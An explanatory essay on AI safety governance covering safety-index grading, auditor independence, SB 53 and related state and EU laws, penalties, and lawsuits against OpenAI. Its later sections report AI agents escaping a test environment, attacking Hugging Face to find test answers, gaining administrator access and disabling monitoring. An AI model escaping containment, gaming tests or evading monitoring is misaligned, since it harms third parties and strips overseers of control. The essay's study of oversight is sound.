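Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain and decide how much weight to give each indicator within it. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores, weighting them equally. If three reviewers gave a company a B and two Cs for one domain, its score there would be (3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3, or 2.33.

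Because all domains have equal weight, the four indicators on existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI) count as much as the ten on information sharing. Anthropic did worst on existential safety, with a D+. Its six published letter grades average 2.55, slightly below its overall score, presumably because the institute rounds the letters. Without existential safety, they would average 2.8. Readers who think extreme risks are remote would therefore rate Anthropic higher than the institute did, and readers who think these risks matter most would rate it lower.

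The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. Two Cs would produce the same average as an A and an F.

Most of the evidence is public, but the institute also sends companies a 35-question survey on subjects they seldom publish much about, such as whistleblowing and internal use of models. This year it also included questions about evaluators' financial ties to the companies they test. The four companies that didn't answer came last. Not answering probably lowered their grades a little, because answering is one of the indicators, but companies that neglect safety may also be less inclined to answer.

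The institute can't verify the answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The survey has three questions on internal use, so honest answers from the example company could reveal the nine days when its engineers used the stronger model without precautions.

Mistral, which came last, releases the weights of many of its models, and one can reasonably object to grading open models this way. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, but stopping them is nearly impossible once they have the weights. Open models also let any researcher run tests without asking permission or submitting a report for redaction, something Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer.

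The objection explains only part of Mistral's score, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release their weights and all three scored higher. The ease of removing safeguards from open models is a real danger as well as a quirk of the grading. The reviewers also faulted Mistral for having no full safety framework, which an open developer could write as easily as a closed one.

The Index is more independent than the arrangements inside companies, since no developer chooses its reviewers or edits its grades. But the reviewers see very little that the companies don't want to show them. The two kinds of check are more useful together. If METR confirmed Anthropic's answers to the institute's survey, for instance, the reviewers could rely on them.

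### What made auditors independent

Financial auditing began with similar weaknesses. The Securities Act of 1933 required American companies selling shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their accounts, but companies still chose and paid the accountants. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. (Accenture, Anthropic's evaluator, began as Andersen's consulting arm and separated from it shortly before the scandal.)

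Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, not executives, now hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The act also created a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work, funded by a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. These reforms took almost 70 years and a scandal, but the audited company still pays the auditor.

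AI evaluation could copy most of these rules, including the levy, which is close to the pooled funding Anthropic says it would prefer. But evaluation is harder than auditing in three ways. Accountants have detailed standards to apply, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that there are none yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. An auditor can ask a bank whether a company's cash exists, but nobody outside a developer can confirm what its unreleased model can do. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem auditors don't have with accounts.

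The most useful feature of a financial audit is that the auditor can refuse to sign. A listed company can't file a proper annual report without an audit, so its executives have to deal with the auditor's objections. An AI evaluator who refuses to endorse a model's safety has no comparable power, although Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

The example company could give its evaluator some of that power by contract. The trustee who already holds the company's penalty money could choose and pay the evaluator for a fixed three-year term. When a model crosses the threshold, staff would regain access to it only after the evaluator signed a statement that the precautions were in place. The contract could give the evaluator 14 days to decide, after which the board's safety committee would decide and publish its reasons, so that a slow evaluator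 could not hold up the company indefinitely. The evaluator could still make a mistake, but the research team could no longer replace it with a more agreeable one.

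## Legal duties to publish and report, and the penalties

The example company agreed voluntarily to its evaluator's checks and could drop them when the three-year contract ends. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and be honest about whether they have done so, or face a penalty. Each developer still writes its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has a broader one.

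### How a plan becomes a duty

California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The company sets its own thresholds and doesn't need state approval for the document, so the example company could set its hacking threshold at 50 or at 90.

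The requirement that a company comply with its own framework makes the biggest difference. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked embarrassment or a claim that it had misled its customers. Now the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for the breach itself, without proving that anyone was hurt or deceived. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

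At the example company, 40 engineers spent nine days using a model above the threshold, which looks like a clear breach. If the company had also told the public during that time that it was following its framework, it might have committed two violations.

The company has one possible defence. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The company's test measures whether a model can write an attack, which a human hacker might then use. Its lawyers could argue that a rule about helping human hackers falls outside the framework the law enforces. The attorney general could reply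 that a hacker might leave the model to run the attack by itself.

A company can also change its framework quite easily, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. If the example company raised its threshold to 70 on 1 March, staff could use the model on 2 March and the public might not learn of the change until 31 March. The change would make later use legal, but it would probably not excuse the nine days before it.

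### Four laws compared

A New York State Senate (2026) bill rewrote New York's RAISE Act into its current form, and Illinois's SB 315 is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU AI Act dates from 2024, and its voluntary 2025 Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet the Act's more general duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties some other way.

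| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
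| **What they publish** | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to limit risk |
| **What goes confidentially to government** | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | Under the code, the full framework and a report on each model |
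| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Outside checks** | No audit; the framework must cover the use of outside assessors | The same as California | Annual independent audit | Under the code, outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
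| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for staff who manage serious safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel | None in this law | Similar to California | The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial services office receives reports | Attorney general | European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
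| **Dates** | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The state laws share most of their wording. In all three, a smaller developer whose model passes the computing threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. But the main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller company that neglects these duties faces no fine under those clauses, even if its model is dangerous. SB 53 states that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

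### Which incidents count

The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the state laws define narrowly. An event qualifies if someone dies or is injured because thieves accessed a model's weights or the developer lost control of the model, or if a catastrophic risk actually causes harm. The only other qualifying event is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

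OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's AI law, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. California's attorney general later sued the company over the break-in under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

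The theft of the example company's stronger model would be worse, but the company would not have to report it to any of the three states as an incident until the thieves used the model to injure someone. By then, a warning would be much less useful. The EU's code, by contrast, gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, a company has 15 days from "discovering" an incident. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose staff had good grounds for suspicion on 1 March and confirmed the incident on 20 March. The company would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March, but it could argue that California's deadline was 4 April. All three laws allow companies to amend their reports, because a report written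 within three days is likely to contain mistakes.

The public will learn very little from these reports. All three states exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly totals, starting with California in 2027. This protects security details, but a hospital won't be able to find out which developer's model was involved in an attack on another hospital.

### The first test of SB 53

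OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

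The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High hacking ability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

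OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the system card, the extra safeguards were necessary only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and expert judgement indicated that the model lacked this ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

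The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's position is weak however the wording is read, because the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. When it could not be sure about hacking ability, it assumed the model had it and added safeguards, but it assumed the model lacked autonomy and left those safeguards out, though it was unsure about that too. It had some evidence that the model lacked autonomy, but a company without a reliable test should probably be cautious in both cases.

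Ambiguity may also be a weak defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its duty to comply with its framework. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it did not might reduce the penalty without removing the violation. OpenAI could have avoided the risk by changing the framework before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law asks companies for little more than to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

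The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has since announced no finding or penalty over the complaint. Until it announces one, other companies may conclude that unclear wording is safer. The example company's framework requires "stronger precautions" without listing them, so its lawyers could argue that making the 40 engineers use longer passwords was enough. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" might make that argument harder to make.

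### What the penalties are worth

The example company earns $20 billion a year, or about $38,000 a minute, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of its revenue. For Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the same penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would cost the example company $600 million, or nearly 11 days' revenue.

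The state figures apply to each violation, and the laws don't specify how to count violations. A court could treat the engineers' use of the model as one violation, as nine (one for each day), or as 360 (one for each engineer on each day). The table shows the highest possible penalty in each case, assuming that New York and Illinois would charge the higher rate for every violation after the first, even within a single case.

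| How the court counts | California | New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| One for each day | $9 million | $25 million |
| One for each engineer on each day | $360 million | $1,078 million |

The outcome in the bottom row is unlikely, because penalties depend on severity and nobody was harmed. But a company's lawyers can't dismiss it until a court has ruled on the point.

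How well a penalty deters a company also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught. Suppose it would make $50 million in profit by using the model early, with a one in five chance that a regulator would find out. The expected penalty for a single violation in California would be 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. In the EU it would be up to 0.2 × $600 million, or $120 million, if the Act covered this use of the model, so only the EU penalty could exceed the profit.

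The company's own rewritten pledge, with its $200 million penalty, would deter more than California's law. At the same one in five chance of discovery, the expected cost would be $40 million, still less than the $50 million profit. If the pledge's outside evaluator raised that chance to four in five, the expected cost would be $160 million. Illinois's audits should also make discovery more likely, but a company making $50 million would still profit even if it were certain to pay the $1 million fine.

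### What else might deter a company

Losing the right to sell a model would cost a developer far more than a state fine. The example company's stronger model brings in $12 billion a year, so each day off the market would cost the company about $33 million. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The state laws do not expressly give their attorneys general this power. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about ten minutes of the example company's revenue.

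A state finding that a company had broken its framework could also lead to other losses. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so the finding might help customers or shareholders who were suing the company for other reasons. Large customers might ask about it too, especially governments and banks, which have their own regulators to satisfy.

The risk that employees will report a developer may be the most effective deterrent in California. Under SB 53, a developer can't retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues can ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that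 it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois's law has similar protections but not this rule on proof.

However, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The example company's safety officer would qualify, but most of the 40 engineers probably would not, though California's general whistleblower law may protect them. The section also does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell, so it would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researcher who said the company had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

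### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments face an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. The law lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions, while the state collects evidence about whether the precautions work. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

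The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Companies give the same reason for the flexible tests in their own pledges.

Critics complain that legislators removed most of the verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) explains that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then set up the expert group whose work shaped SB 53. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion.

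SB 53 was once stronger. An earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030, a date that gave the few existing AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no audits. New York's law also lost its audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines before it was final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the fines at up to $10 million and $30 million. Even $10 million is less than five hours of the example company's revenue, so the loss of the audits probably matters more than the lower fines.

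Illinois has restored the audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material failure to comply, including failures to follow the developer's own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A competent auditor with the example company's access log should find the nine days.

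The auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A developer with a threshold of 90 could pass every year while its staff used a model that scored 85. Another New York State Senate (2026) bill, introduced in May, would address this by setting minimum standards for large developers' frameworks. New York's new office can also require extra reports by regulation, without new legislation.

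### What the industry objects to

Companies and their lawyers most often object that each state may write different rules. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws. For now, this objection to the three laws is fairly weak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The example company could follow New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere, which would also meet California's 15-day deadline, and use one framework for all three states. The objection would be much stronger if 20 more states passed laws that each defined an incident differently.

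Companies also worry that publication exposes trade secrets and helps attackers. The laws let them redact both kinds of information if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The laws also require the government offices that receive the confidential reports to limit access to them, though developers may reasonably fear leaks.

Large developers have become less hostile to such laws. OpenAI once fought SB 53 and now wants California to toughen it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. The companies' support suggests that an annual audit is workable, though they may also have backed the bill because it would cost them little.

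### State or federal law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". President Trump tried to take AI regulation away from the states with an executive order in December 2025, little more than a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). He told the Justice Department in the order to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by order. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws.

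The administration wants Congress to replace the "fragmented patchwork" with federal legislation, according to Pozza, Scott and White's summary of the New York law. The duties it would accept in return are less clear. Reuters quoted Trump in early November 2026 as saying he didn't mind "guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

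Dario Amodei's proposals for federal law go well beyond the state laws. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November, he calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The example company, where the score rose from 20 to 60, would have faced this delay. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

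The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would leave less to companies' discretion. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. For the example company, a year of fines would come to at least $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue, which is much closer to the EU's maximum penalty than to California's.

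A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, which would let Illinois keep its audits and New York its 72-hour reporting deadline. If the law instead set a maximum, weak federal requirements could cancel both. Officials in California and New York can already accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of state incident reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. But Congress can override a state law regardless of its text, and California's SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

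If Congress cancelled the state laws before enacting the federal duties, the example company's framework would become a voluntary promise again, and the attorney general could no longer seek even the $1 million.

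## Suing over safety promises and dangerous testing

A company that has broken no AI law can still be sued under older laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two such laws over how it tests models before release. The example company's engineers also broke its rules with an unreleased model, so the case gives some idea of what the company might face.

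### What the older laws cover

Laws against deceptive business practices apply when a company misleads people about something that matters to their decisions. Even true statements can mislead if they leave out important facts. For example, a company might mislead people by advertising its careful monitoring without disclosing that the monitoring has failed. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful and unfair practices as well as fraudulent ones, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

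A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Officials first brought nuisance claims over blocked roads and foul smells, and later over lead paint and opioids. These claims don't depend on anything the company said, so they are useful against a company that keeps quiet. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. A California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids.

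Negligence is mainly a claim for victims, who must show that a company owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them damage. Hugging Face could try this against OpenAI, though courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which make up most of the damage from hacking. The law is also unsettled on what a developer owes to strangers. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

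Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product, sometimes even if the seller was careful. Plaintiffs have used it in lawsuits over chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, and claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Proving a defect may be difficult. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs traditionally have to identify a specific design flaw, but even a model's developer often can't trace an answer to a particular piece of programming.

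Florida combined all of these claims in a ten-count suit in June and asked the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to the National Law Review (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users.

Except for deception, none of these claims would easily cover the nine days when 40 engineers at the example company used a model above its threshold. Nobody had bought the model, so the company had sold no defective product. Nobody suffered damage, so there is no claim for negligence, and it would be hard to show that the engineers endangered a considerable number of people. The state could sue for deception if the company's website claimed during those nine days that nobody used such a model without the precautions.

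### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The main one was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The models worked as agents, acting without a person directing each step, and were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment.

OpenAI's AI agents escaped testing and reached the internet. According to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform might hold the test's answers and looked for them there instead of solving the problems. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat and succeeded, according to Slashdot's *California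 Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five of its customers' datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. That is fairly little damage for an attack of this size, which weakens any claim based on victims' losses. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July.

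### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The state accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public with four kinds of assurance:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges was happening |
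|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage. | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. |
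| It monitored its models robustly, as its Preparedness Framework requires. | It had not put that monitoring in place, and by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It pressed on with tests despite evidence that the safeguards could not contain its models. |

California also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or misused the public code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites, and that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued. The 80-plus incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

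The state has to fit these facts to the legal tests:

| Test | Alleged facts that fit it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent practice:** the public was likely to be misled | The four assurances above | Words such as "appropriate" may be too vague to be false |
| **Unfair practice:** the harm outweighs the benefit | OpenAI put strangers at risk in order to develop models faster | The known damage is small, and testing can reveal dangers before release |
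| **Unlawful practice:** the conduct broke another law | Agents entered other organisations' systems without permission | Hacking offences usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI chose the targets |
| **Public nuisance:** the conduct unreasonably affects a considerable number of people | Any system connected to the internet could be at risk | The known victims are a few organisations, and most of the danger lies in the future |

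The claim about constant oversight looks the strongest, because a court can compare it with OpenAI's own records. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because a judge would have to accept that a risk of future attacks on hospitals or power grids already affects the public, even though the agents' known targets included neither.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and CBS News and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describe the same two claims. Leaving out SB 53 is slightly surprising, because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework and the state alleges that OpenAI didn't. However, the break-in reportedly fell outside SB 53's narrow rules on incidents, and the wording of OpenAI's framework has already caused one dispute. The older laws let the state avoid arguing about the incident rules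 or the framework's wording.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. He also denied that the company had stonewalled investigators, said it had briefed them several times, and said it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

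He has a point about the choice of defendant, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But this is a poor defence to the claims themselves, because a danger that every developer knows about is easier to foresee.

The dispute over OpenAI's cooperation will depend on documents. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI might have good reasons to protect technical details, but those reasons wouldn't explain why it withheld a basic description of each incident, if it did.

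### What OpenAI could lose

California is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation, against each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, or about ten minutes of the example company's revenue. Other ways of counting give very different totals:

| What the court counts | Violations | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
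| Each kind of assurance, once | 4 | $20,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in that attack | about 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person misled, supposing there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The largest figures are unlikely, because judges can set a lower amount for each violation and consider how serious the conduct was. But a court could still count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

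The court orders could matter more than the penalties. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards.

An episode on 20 September suggests what such an order might contain. The state alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A judge could require runs to stop automatically when an alarm goes off. The court wouldn't need much technical judgement to order this, and an inspector could easily check compliance.

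An order that delays a model would also cost the example company far more than the basic penalty of $400,000. Its stronger model earns about $33 million a day, so each day of delay would cost more than 80 times the penalty. If a court decided that a tenth of the company's $2 billion annual profit came from unsafe testing, the court could take $200 million. The state would struggle to prove such a share, because tests earn nothing directly and nobody measures what they contribute to later products.

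Ho also suggested that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could still help if it required OpenAI to publish a description of every incident, but the company would probably pay a good deal to avoid that requirement.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Myrow describes an industry-wide investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen states have separately told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

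The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. To prove unfairness, it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

Both tests concern consumers, so a company could argue that somebody who uses ChatGPT to plan meals doesn't choose it because of how OpenAI contains unreleased models. That argument is weaker against a bank that bought the product after reading about the company's security.

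The commission also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled with the commission in 2012 over broken privacy promises without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A similar order against an AI developer could be useful, but getting one might take years.

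### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, on the Russian trade site Sostav, the plaintiffs argue that the companies can't adequately control their systems. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

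One advantage of the suit over California's is that an order would cover five leading developers at once, so each would be less afraid of falling behind the others if it stopped.

The claim has serious legal weaknesses. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. Non-profits can sometimes meet this test by showing that they spent resources responding to the practice, but the companies will dispute that. The plaintiffs must also show that what the companies do now is unfair, and an executive's forecast of a future catastrophe doesn't establish that.

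Even a sympathetic judge would hesitate to order the halt. The court would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, supervise research at five companies, and set the conditions for ending the halt, while legislators were still debating the same questions. A narrower request, such as a ban on testing hacking agents with a live internet connection, would be easier to grant and would address what happened in July.

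### Whether lawsuits teach companies to say less

Much of the case against OpenAI rests on its own statements. The promises at issue come from its framework and assurances, and its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, help show that it could foresee the danger. In October it reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Public Citizen's suit and the subscribers' antitrust case also draw on executives' public statements. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a developer to make fewer promises and publish less.

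A developer that said nothing would avoid most claims of deception, but it could still face the nuisance claim and claims by victims. California also blames OpenAI for disclosing too little, since it had made only 27 of the 80 or more incidents public. The subpoena did not stop OpenAI from publishing its October and November findings, but this is weak evidence about the long term, because a large penalty could still lead it to disclose less.

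Vaguer promises seem the more likely result. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they can't simply withdraw it, but they can choose its wording. A court can check a promise of "constant oversight" against a log, but "appropriate safeguards" could describe almost anything. If OpenAI lost only on "constant oversight," lawyers at other companies would replace that phrase with "appropriate safeguards."

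The example company faces a similar choice about its nine days. Suppose the state would seek $40 million for them. If the company discloses them, it has a one in two chance of having to pay, an expected cost of $20 million. If it hides them, the state has a one in five chance of finding out, which makes the expected cost only $8 million. A company that looked only at these numbers would keep quiet. Three changes in the rules could reverse the result:

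| Rule | Expected cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $20 million | $8 million |
| Compulsory disclosure, with audits that raise the chance of discovery to four in five | $20 million | $32 million |
| A higher penalty, $120 million, for a breach the company concealed | $20 million | $24 million |
| A lower penalty, $10 million, for a breach the company reported promptly | $5 million | $8 million |

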